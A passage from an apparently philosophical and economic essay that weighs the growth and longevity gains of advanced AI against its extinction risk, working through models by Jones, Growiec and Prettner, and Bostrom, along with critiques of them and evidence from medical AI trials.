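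4. The total risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.045), or about 4 per cent.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), *v*(*c*) = 6 + ln(*c*), which rises much more slowly. It reaches 10 only when ln(*c*) = 4, which means consumption has grown 55-fold. That growth takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. For comparison, Jones notes that US output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

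| γ | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2 per cent |

If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, people should never start. The expected loss in the first year would be 2 per cent times 6, or 12 per cent of a year's consumption, while the gain would be only 10 per cent. This holds for every γ, because *v* is 6 today whatever γ is. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. He also says that growth of 10 per cent is deliberately generous to AI, since the US economy has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years.

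With γ = 2, even the best choice is only slightly better than doing nothing. Utility is 6 today and would be 6.36 after 4.5 years of AI. Multiplying 6.36 by the 96 per cent chance of survival gives about 6.08, just over 1 per cent more than today.

### Why a longer life gains value as people get richer

The idea that a year of life becomes more valuable as consumption rises comes from earlier research on health. Hall and Jones (2007) argue that health spending takes a growing share of national income because people who already consume a lot gain little from "a third car, yet another television", while an extra year to enjoy what they own doesn't lose value in the same way. Summarizing this research in NBER Reporter (2013), Jones adds that the health share has risen in every OECD country with data, so the American health system alone can't explain the trend.

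*Life and Growth* (2016) applies the idea to inventions that may kill people. In an earlier version, Jones finds that for many standard utility functions, including logarithmic utility, "safety eventually trumps economic growth". The best rate of growth can then be well below what is technically possible, and in some cases falls to zero.

The stopping rule also implies that ordinary progress makes the gamble less attractive, which is close to what Joy and McKibben felt about rich societies. If the United States grew at 2 per cent a year for 50 years without advanced AI, consumption would rise by a factor of about 2.7. With γ = 2, *v* would then be about 18 instead of 6, and people should start an AI that offered 10 per cent growth only if its annual risk was below 0.56 per cent, compared with 1.67 per cent today.

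### How the stopping point differs from a threshold

A defender of sufficiency might hope to use the rule as a measure of enough. However, the level at which people should stop depends on how dangerous the AI is. With γ = 2 and growth of 10 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Annual risk of extinction | Consumption at which to stop (today = 1) | Years | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | Never start | 0 | 0 |
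| 1 per cent | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 3 | 11 | 5 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 14.4 | 27 | 3 per cent |
| 0 | Never stop | No limit | 0 |

Under Jones's rule, people should stop at 1.57 times today's consumption, but continue to 14 times if engineers make the AI ten times safer. If the risk disappeared, they would have no reason to stop. Someone who thinks that people have enough at 1.57 times today's consumption would hardly say that they need 14 times as much because the AI is safer. Jones's argument therefore supports premise 4 (that further gains do not justify the risk) without needing premise 1 (that a threshold exists), but it does not support restraint towards a safe technology.

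The rule offers a good answer to Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Anyone who refuses the AI at a 2 per cent annual risk can explain why today's level of consumption is a reasonable place to stay without claiming that it is the best possible. *v* reaches 5 at six sevenths of today's consumption, so they would have taken the gamble at any level below that and refused it at any level above.

People with different incomes should therefore accept different levels of risk. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half the American average has a *v* of 2.5 and should accept an AI with an annual risk of up to 4 per cent. A person who consumes twice the average has a *v* of 13 and should refuse anything above about 0.8 per cent. For this reason, Jones expects poorer people in both rich and poor countries to be more willing to accept the risk. That would be reasonable, since the same increase in consumption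 benefits them more. But the AI would put everyone at risk together, so rich and poor people could not each have the level of risk they would choose.

The formula probably exaggerates how much more risk poorer people should accept. With γ = 2, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which would mean that life at that level is no better than death. Billions of people live on less and plainly value their lives. Jones notes, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, that *v* should not fall below 1, because people would at least give up their consumption to stay alive. In this example, *v* falls below 1 when consumption drops below about $11,400. The direction of the result is reasonable for someone moderately poorer than the average American, but we cannot use the numbers to determine how much risk the world's poorest people should accept.

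### A single gamble, and a longer life

In Jones's second model, people either adopt AI permanently or never adopt it. Adoption carries a one-time risk, and Jones calculates how large this risk can be before they should refuse. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows at 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite immediately, an extreme case that Jones calls a singularity. AI might also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years.

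For γ = 2, with Jones's other assumptions filled in, the welfare of a society is

7/(0.01 + *m*) − 1/(0.01 + *m* + *g*)

where *m* is the death rate and *g* the growth rate. (The 0.01 is the discount rate after allowing for births.) The first term is the welfare that people would have with infinite consumption, and the second is what they miss by having less. The acceptable risk is 1 minus welfare without AI divided by welfare with it.

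| | Welfare | Acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 350 − 25 = 325 | |
| AI with fast growth | 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 | 4.9 per cent |
| AI with infinite consumption | 350 − 0 = 350 | 7.1 per cent |
| Fast growth and half the deaths | 466.7 − 8.7 = 458 | 29 per cent |
| Infinite consumption and half the deaths | 466.7 − 0 = 466.7 | 30 per cent |

The first two cut-offs are low because people already have 325 out of a possible 350, so even infinite consumption could add only 25. A longer life raises the maximum from 350 to 467 because people have more years in which to enjoy what they consume. Jones says longer life is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change how long people can expect to live.

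By the same formula, an AI that halved deaths and left growth at 2 per cent would justify a risk of about 26 per cent. Almost all of the 29 per cent therefore comes from longer life rather than faster growth.

With γ = 3, the cut-offs are even lower if AI does not lengthen life, at 1.9 per cent for fast growth and 2.6 per cent for infinite consumption. If AI halves deaths, both are still about 27 per cent. With γ very close to 1, people should accept a 35 per cent risk for fast growth alone and a 93 per cent risk for infinite consumption.

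These figures matter because some are above and some below the risk that AI researchers expect. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. With γ = 2, a 10 per cent risk would be too high even in exchange for infinite consumption, but well worth taking for an AI that doubled life expectancy. For someone who accepts the survey's estimates, the decision would therefore depend mainly on how much AI would improve health.

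Jones (2025) comes closest to a sufficiency argument in slides for a November 2025 talk, where he says "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV". He continues that people need more years of life to enjoy the high living standards they already have. This is half of the sufficiency argument, but he uses it to justify running a large risk. He says that each person dies from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters.

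The comparison assumes that the death rate would stay at 1 per cent for ever without AI. If ordinary medicine could lower it to 0.75 per cent, the acceptable risk with fast growth would fall from 29 to about 18 per cent. This is the second half of premise 2, that people can get what matters without the technology, and here it changes the answer a good deal. (Bostrom's model of when to develop superintelligence also depends on what medicine could achieve without it.)

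Jones finds that giving later generations more weight justifies taking less risk if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. When he does this by lowering the discount rate, the cut-off for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from 30 to 91 per cent, because later generations would live longer too.

The 91 per cent figure partly reflects an assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths would make the population grow faster for ever. Jones therefore considers a simpler case, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. Someone who adds up the welfare of all generations, weighting each equally, should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. A person who valued each year of their own life equally should accept the same odds for themselves. Someone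 who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the separate deaths of its members would accept only a lower risk.

### The evidence on gamma

The results depend heavily on γ, and economists disagree about its value. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, test values from 0.7 to 2, a range they say comfortably covers the reasonable estimates, and cite Hall (1988), Chetty (2006) and Guvenen (2006). Hall found that Americans hardly move their spending from one year to another when interest rates change, which in the standard model implies a γ well above 2. Chetty inferred γ from how people's working hours respond to their wages and concluded that it is below 2. Guvenen suggested that such disagreements arise partly because wealthy shareholders respond to interest rates much more than other people do.

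A γ above 2 would strengthen the case for caution, but varying γ between 1 and 2 is enough to change the decision. At γ = 1.5, Jones's first model gives about eight years of AI, a 2.25-fold rise in consumption and a total risk of 8 per cent. In his second model, the cut-off for fast growth falls from 35 per cent near γ = 1 to about 10 per cent at γ = 1.5 and 4.9 per cent at γ = 2.

This is a problem for defenders of sufficiency who rely on surveys of life satisfaction. The logarithmic curve that fits those surveys has a γ of 1, and on that curve people should accept a one-in-three risk of extinction to become 55 times richer. To justify caution with the same data, they would have to argue that the curve flattens further at incomes nobody has yet had.

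No one has measured γ at such incomes. Growiec and Prettner, who call the subject "uncharted territory", also point out that the estimates come from decisions about ordinary spending, and that it isn't obvious how those decisions relate to people's caution about extinction.

Jones gives another reason to prefer values of γ above 1. If γ is 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. Many people would agree, but this is a moral judgement about the result, not a measurement of γ. Defenders of sufficiency make a similar judgement when they say that no amount of wealth could be worth such a gamble.

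Growiec and Prettner reach much stricter limits than Jones. They compare growth of 30 per cent a year under AI with 1.75 per cent without it, and use a discount rate of 3 per cent. At γ = 1 people should accept a 45 per cent risk of immediate extinction, at γ = 1.5 only 0.28 per cent, and at γ = 2 about 0.001 per cent. (One passage of the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028 per cent, but its table shows a probability of 0.0028.)

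Most of the difference from Jones comes from how they measure consumption. They express it as a multiple of the minimum at which life is worth living, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At γ = 1.5, a year of life would then be worth about 430 times a year's consumption, far more than the six times that Jones takes from US policy. Keeping their growth and discount rates but using Jones's value of six would raise the acceptable risk at γ = 1.5 from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. Their low figures therefore don't independently support his.

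The same assumption affects their results for an AI that is certain to kill everyone, but only after a delay. At γ = 1.5, people should accept such an AI if extinction would come at least 196 years after it takes control, while at γ = 1 the minimum is 42 years.

### What the formula leaves out

Jones's value for a year of life is uncertain. His 2025 paper keeps the $10 million figure but puts average consumption at $56,000, which would make *v* about 4.5 instead of 6. People could then accept an annual risk of up to 2.2 per cent for growth of 10 per cent, so they should start the AI in the 2 per cent case, although with γ = 2 they should stop within a year. A fairly small change in the inputs therefore reverses the verdict "never start".

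Correcting another omission would strengthen the case for restraint. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, but acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. Growiec and Prettner support that view with an evolutionary argument that births can make up for individual deaths but not for the loss of everyone. Giving extinction twice the weight that Jones does would have the same effect as doubling *δ*. In the example with a 1 per cent annual risk, people should then never start, even with logarithmic utility.

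The first model also assumes that consumption grows only while the AI is running. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year when the AI is off. In one case, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 to 15 years, and in another it falls to zero. The effect is small in most of the other cases.

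The same post considers AI that also increases the number of people, for example by improving medicine or creating digital minds. If the population grows at a rate *n* while the AI runs, the rule becomes *v*(*c*) = *g*/(*δ* − *n*). Once *n* is larger than *δ*, people should never stop. This follows only if new people can make up for a risk to those already alive, which H.F. and many others would deny.

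Jones leaves out safety research as well, though he says it may be best to wait while researchers reduce the risk. The forum post tests a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent, with growth of 30 per cent once the AI is running. The pause raises welfare by up to 3.27 per cent, but only if marginal utility falls slowly and either people discount the future little or the risk falls to 0.9 per cent. In the other cases it lowers welfare slightly by delaying the benefits. According to a correction in August 2025, the code for the best length of pause had an error, and the new code finds some non-zero pauses to be optimal.

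How much a safety pause helps depends on what people do during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates how much danger each month of pause would remove, given how fast safety knowledge grows in the meantime, and finds that a pause lowers the total danger only at some stages of development. It also considers a ceiling on the risk people accept in any one month, which can require a pause at the start.

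### Spending on safety, and slower growth

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that development will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head.

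In his main example, AI carries a one-off 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending one year's entire output on safety would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 per cent of its output each year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending did little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations.

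These results give defenders of restraint some support, because they show that even selfish people should give up a lot of consumption to avoid extinction. That is hard to explain unless further consumption matters much less to them than staying alive. But a 1 per cent risk is below all the cut-offs in Jones's second model at γ = 2, so people who accept both models should develop the AI and spend heavily on safety.

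Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that the benefits may come more slowly than the 10 per cent example assumes. He argues that most production depends on a chain of tasks, and that the tasks machines cannot yet do hold back the rest. Computers have become vastly faster since the 1970s, but people still have to decide what to calculate. These "weak links" delay the gains, though they may make the dangers arrive sooner, since someone could do great damage by using AI to attack a single link, such as the financial system or a virology laboratory. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reads the article as strong support for expecting only modest growth in the medium term.

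Jones does not apply these findings to his stopping rule, but doing so would lower *g*/*δ*. If AI brought 4 per cent growth instead of 10, people with a *v* of 6 should refuse an annual risk above 0.67 per cent. They should then turn down the AI in his original example, which carries a 1 per cent risk, whatever the value of γ.

The rule also describes a society that makes one decision and counts everyone's losses. In slides from February 2026, Jones points out that AI companies do not take full account of the risks they impose on other people, so a company could have good commercial reasons to continue well past the point where society should stop. He asks whether governments should tax the specialised chips that AI runs on and use the money for safety research. He also thinks that spending $100 billion a year on safety, a third of 1 per cent of US output, would be easy to justify.

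## The objection that people still lack enough

Jones found that an AI that halved the death rate would justify a much larger risk than one that only made people richer. His result points to the sufficiency argument's most vulnerable premise, that people have enough or can get it without the technology (premise 2).

For many people the first half of that premise is false. The World Bank estimates that about 808 million people, a tenth of the world's population, lived on less than $3.00 a day in 2025, its threshold for extreme poverty. The United Nations estimates that 4.8 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2023. The World Health Organization attributes at least 43 million deaths in 2021 to noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes. Of those who died, 18 million were under 70, most of them in low- and middle-income countries.

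A defender of restraint can reply that these people could reach the threshold through redistribution and existing medicine. That reply doesn't work against the more radical objection that nobody has enough life. A healthy and prosperous 50-year-old will probably be dead within 40 years, and redistribution can't prevent that.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this version in detail. He is answering people who want to halt AI development, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He puts the current death toll at 170,000 a day, which agrees with the United Nations' estimate of about 62 million a year.

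Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill them within months. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the surgery is, how long the patient would live afterwards, and whether a better surgeon might soon be available. People who already have enough would have no reason to play Russian roulette, but the heart patient lacks enough, and Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in a similar position.

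His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. An average person has about 40 years left to live. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 per cent a year, and anyone who kept that rate for ever would live for about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could reverse ageing and so give everyone this death rate. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody immediately, it raises life expectancy when

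(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. The exact figure of 1,400 years matters little, since 400 would still give a limit of 90 per cent.

Bostrom does not present 97 per cent as an acceptable risk. When a reader took it that way, he replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises and leaves out many important factors. His later models include some of these factors.

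### How long to wait

In the second model, people can delay the launch while researchers make it safer. The drawback is that people keep dying while they wait. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of them die each year, the constant rate at which people live another 40 years on average. The actual death rate is nearer 0.8 per cent because most people die old, whereas the model applies the same risk at every age.

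Example:

Suppose safety research lowers the risk by a tenth each year. If the risk is now 50 per cent, waiting a year removes 5 percentage points. In that year 2.5 per cent of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk falls to 20 per cent, waiting a year removes only 2 points. It also deprives 2.5 × 0.8 = 2 per cent of people of a long life, so the gain and the loss are equal. The stopping point under Bostrom's exact formula is 19 per cent.

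He then adds three adjustments. A discount rate of 3 per cent a year makes distant years count for less. A quality weight makes a year of life after the launch worth twice as much as a year now. Finally, each extra year adds less value than the one before. The table shows the effect of adding these in turn, with the risk still falling by a tenth each year. The delays in the last row are Bostrom's published results, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

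| Model | Risk below which launching now beats never launching | Best delay if the risk starts at 20 per cent | Starts at 50 per cent | Starts at 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97 per cent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3 per cent discounting | 44 per cent | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good | 72 per cent | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
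| And strongly diminishing value | 56 per cent | 1.9 years | 9.0 years | 13.0 years |

Discounting alone reduces the limit from 97 to 44 per cent, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. The improvement in quality then raises the limit again. But a better future shortens the delay only up to a point. At these rates, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately at a risk above 34 per cent, since people could improve their chance of reaching it by waiting.

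The best delay also depends on how quickly safety improves. With all three adjustments, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results:

| Fall in risk each year | Risk starts at 5 per cent | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 per cent | 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch | Never launch |
| 0.1 per cent | No delay | 1 month | 4.4 years | 123 years | 294 years |
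| 1 per cent | No delay | 1.3 months | 7.1 years | 33 years | 47 years |
| 10 per cent | No delay | 1.9 years | 9.0 years | 13.0 years | 14.5 years |
| 50 per cent | 6.4 months | 2.4 years | 3.7 years | 4.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 per cent | 7.8 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.9 years |

If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. If it hardly improves, waiting achieves little, so people should go ahead at once unless the risk is very high. Delays of several decades appear only where the risk starts at 80 per cent or more and safety improves slowly.

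In reality, safety would probably improve faster at some times than at others. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have a system that could become superintelligent, because they could then study the system itself and use it to help with their research. He therefore often finds it best to build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years to make it safer before using it widely. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, researchers repeatedly test the system's safety and launch it sooner if it passes. In Bostrom's models, a permanent halt is best only if the risk is extremely high and nobody can reduce it.

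### Priority to the worst off, and the full cup

People who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch of advanced AI than people who are young and comfortable. They have less to lose, and the old and ill may not live to see a later one. Giving priority to the worst off therefore shortens the optimal delay. Bostrom reports that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

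How much priority old people should get depends on what counts as being badly off. Bostrom rejects the view that people have a weaker claim because they have already lived longer. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it.

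Bostrom then considers a sufficiency view of life, which he calls the "full cup". On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer is not significantly better. This is close to Crisp's intuition that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best delay significantly longer, because superintelligence would offer less and the young would have many years to lose.

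He rejects the full cup because he suspects that people confuse old age with the illness, pain and loneliness that now come with it. If medicine restored their health and their friends lived on too, he sees no reason why a year at 71 should be worth less than a year at 69. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

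The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence that they would risk their remaining years for the chance of centuries more, because people who will hardly give up a month of life might also refuse a 20 per cent risk of losing those years.

The full cup isn't enough for a defender of restraint either, because they would have to set a threshold for the quality of life as well as its length. If success added no useful years but made the remaining ones twice as good, Bostrom's general formula would still allow a risk of up to 50 per cent.

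### Whether extra centuries count for less

Income adds less to wellbeing as people get richer, and a defender might hope that extra years of life work the same way. Bostrom agrees that they probably do, to some extent. As he says, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once.

He takes the rate of decline from research in health economics, where the value of a life of *t* years is roughly proportional to *t* raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. With his middle figure of 0.74, people should refuse the coin toss but accept the same gamble if the chance of winning were above 60 per cent. In the first model, a power of 0.74 lowers the limit from 97 to about 93 per cent. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent would require a power of about 0.03, at which a life 35 times as long would be only about a ninth better.

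So the value of extra years of life falls much more slowly than the value of extra consumption does in Jones's model with a gamma of 2. But these powers come from judgements about ordinary lifespans, and nobody has had to choose between 40 years and 1,400. One plausible reason for the slower fall, besides the one Hall and Jones gave for health spending, is that people can use an extra year for something new. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that this would not last, because anyone who kept the same character would eventually run out of things worth doing. Even if he was right, that might take several centuries, and people could stop extending their lives when it happened.

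A person might also care less about the distant future because they would have changed so much by then. Discounting captures some of this and has a much larger effect than diminishing returns. But even with both applied, and without the assumption that life becomes twice as good, the highest acceptable risk is still about 32 per cent. If the question is only how long existing people can expect to live, diminishing returns will not make the acceptable risk small.

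### The people who do not yet exist

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who might live in the future, for later work. This is a large omission, because extinction would prevent all those lives. As he notes, he showed in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile on an impersonal view if it makes extinction less likely. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

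His own formula shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. To maximise their own life expectancy, people should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 19 per cent. Waiting 20 years instead would reduce their life expectancy from about 910 to 813 years, or by 11 per cent, but it would also reduce the risk of extinction to 6 per cent. Someone who cared even moderately about humanity's survival would probably choose to wait.

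Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, argues that humanity should delay launching AGI as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly risk that some other disaster ends civilisation. That risk is much smaller than each person's own yearly risk of dying, so humanity should wait longer than its individual members would. Binder finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people should accept more.

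Readers on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI researchers write, mostly attacked this part of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit objected that, besides healthy years for themselves, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Another commenter compared the approach to advising someone who does not want to die and is indifferent to killing others. The commenter added that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might well be extinct.

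Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more complicated view and worth examining separately. He said that people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake or an earlier one for their parents'. He also argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit living citizens than as if they count all possible future citizens equally. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

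A third commenter doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future, citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues. Its participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way, but in the same research, more people did when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Another reader noticed that the first model would then give the same score to a launch that was certain to kill 90 per cent of people and extend the lives of the rest as to one with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. Almost everybody would find the first launch monstrous, even though it would leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results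 are equal, and that the first launch is also more unequal. Both are good reasons to reject it, but the model doesn't include either of them.

### Whether anyone may take the gamble for others

A heart patient chooses whether to have an operation, but superintelligence would affect eight billion people at once, including those who had refused it.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Häggström thinks an average person asked what risk they would accept to live to 1,000 would reject 95 per cent, 20 per cent and even 1 per cent. He considers it paternalistic to overrule them on the ground that they misunderstand their own interests. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, but doesn't demand unanimity because that would amount to a ban.

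Kulveit made the related complaint that a planner seems to decide for the patient. Bostrom answered that analysing the options can help whoever makes the decision, and that patients normally have the final say. This defends the analysis but doesn't settle who could consent on humanity's behalf.

A majority could be wrong to accept the gamble too, since those who voted against it would also die if it failed. Governments impose some risks on people who object, for example by licensing airports and chemical plants, but those risks are thousands of times smaller. A dying person might also complain that nobody asked for their consent to a ban. The usual answer is that failing to save someone is not as bad as killing them. That answer is reasonable, but a ban goes further than failing to help because it stops other people from trying.

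Casal argues that need can excuse harm. But if nobody has enough life, then everybody is in need, including the developers, and her limit never takes effect. A defender who wants to use that limit therefore has to adopt something like the full cup, under which a child with malaria is in need and a healthy 75-year-old is not.

### Whether poverty and illness persist for lack of technology

Bostrom's argument also assumes that people cannot get these benefits in a safer way. For extreme poverty, the assumption looks doubtful. Giving $3.00 a day to each of the 808 million people below the World Bank's line would cost about $885 billion a year, or roughly half a per cent of world output measured in the same prices. Raising them to the line would cost less, because nearly all already have some income. But richer people have so far not chosen to give the money, and war or bad government would keep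 it from reaching many of the poorest.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, extends this point to climate change and world hunger. These problems persist partly because solving them would require huge numbers of people to stop acting in their short-term interest. A superintelligent system would have to find a solution that worked, that everyone found morally acceptable, and that people could carry out in time and at a reasonable cost, but there may be no such solution.

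The chapter also disputes the idea that intelligence is a single scale with superintelligence at the top. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees each have abilities that suit their own lives, and having more of one ability doesn't necessarily mean having more of another. A system better than people at everything might use too much computing power and time to be helpful, while a more limited one might lack the abilities these problems require. The chapter concludes that the benefits are too uncertain to justify serious risks, such as worsening climate change to power more data centres.

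Its doubts about what AI can do rely on research up to 2024, and the systems have improved greatly since then. The point about cooperation does not depend on how capable the systems are, but it also has limits. Mobile phones reached most poor countries because their price fell, rather than through the generosity of rich people. A technology that made food, energy and medicine far cheaper could likewise help the poor before anyone solved the political problem.

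The benefits of advanced AI could also fail to reach people who still lack enough. Bostrom's models assume that everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. If only a tenth of them did, average life expectancy would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk of death in his first model would still be 77 per cent. But nine tenths of people would be risking their lives without the prospect of a longer one, and the poorest would probably be among them. An objection based on their unmet needs cannot rely on that average.

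Disease is a more mixed case. According to the WHO, tuberculosis killed about 1.23 million people in 2024, although doctors have been able to cure most cases with drugs since the 1950s. Most of these deaths are linked to poverty, late diagnosis and treatment that patients could not get or finish. Yet the only licensed vaccine dates from 1921 and protects adults poorly, so better research could save many of the people clinics now miss. Alzheimer's disease has no cure to distribute, so progress against it clearly depends on research.

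The second half of premise 2 is fairly strong for extreme poverty and most child deaths, since people could prevent them with what they already have. It is much weaker for the diseases of old age, which cause most of the 170,000 daily deaths.

### What AI has added to medicine

The trials published in 2025 and 2026 show real but modest benefits, all of them from systems far short of superintelligence.

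In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published one of the most advanced tests of an AI-designed drug. Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that target. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the drug prolongs life.

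Breast screening has much larger trials. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with help from AI. In results from 2025, AI-supported reading found 29 per cent more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. Between screenings, cancers appeared in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. That difference could be due to chance, so the trial has not yet shown that AI saves lives, though it does show that AI can safely reduce radiologists' work.

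A third study is more relevant to poor countries. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on almost 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI assistant to check their decisions made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without one. Their patients did not recover significantly more often. Still, an assistant like this might help a clinic with few doctors use existing medicine better, which would partly address the problem of distribution.

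This suggests that some benefits are available without a superintelligent system, though it does not show how much such a system could do. These benefits might come from tool AI, which people use for particular tasks and which does not pursue goals of its own. If safer medicine raised people's remaining years from 40 to 80, the limit in Bostrom's model with 3 per cent discounting would fall from 44 to 28 per cent. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing would be a reason to delay superintelligence. In one of his examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch, with a lower risk of death than they would face by waiting ten years now.

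He doubts that AI short of superintelligence will produce such treatments soon, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then more time to reach people around the world. But his models let the death rate fall as soon as superintelligence is launched. Its medicines would presumably need testing too, and patients would have particular reason to insist on it. If the medicines took 20 years after the launch to reach people, the 44 per cent limit would fall to about 21 per cent.

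## The objection that stopping growth is itself dangerous

Many critics of restraint doubt that declining a dangerous technology would guarantee people their present wellbeing of 100, as the example near the beginning assumed. A society that stops growing might become intolerant, meet a problem it does not know how to solve, or stay exposed to dangers that a richer society would have paid to remove. Premise 3, that the technology carries a serious risk, would still be true, but holding back would carry a serious risk too. Another objection is that even a safe halt would prevent an enormous number of future lives.

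### Whether politics needs growth

The economist Benjamin Friedman argues that people become more tolerant, generous and democratic when their living standards are rising. Friedman (2006), in *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, concedes a good deal to defenders of sufficiency. As countries get richer, their people live longer, suffer less disease and learn to read, but these gains mostly end at 33 to 40 per cent of American income. Portugal and South Korea had about half of American income per head at the time, and their people lived just as long as Americans. Friedman therefore needs another reason for rich countries to keep growing, and he finds it in how people judge their own lives:

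1. People compare their standard of living with what they or their families had in the past.
2. They also compare it with how the people around them live.
3. Getting ahead by one comparison makes getting ahead by the other less urgent.

Friedman argues that in a growing economy everyone can live better than before, even though they cannot all live better than one another. People who feel they are living better than before have less need to stay ahead of their neighbours, and less reason to object when immigrants or minorities gain. He says there is ample evidence for the first two steps, but that the third is simply an assumption. A review on the website of Equitable Growth compares his picture of society to a bicycle, which is stable only while its wheels are turning.

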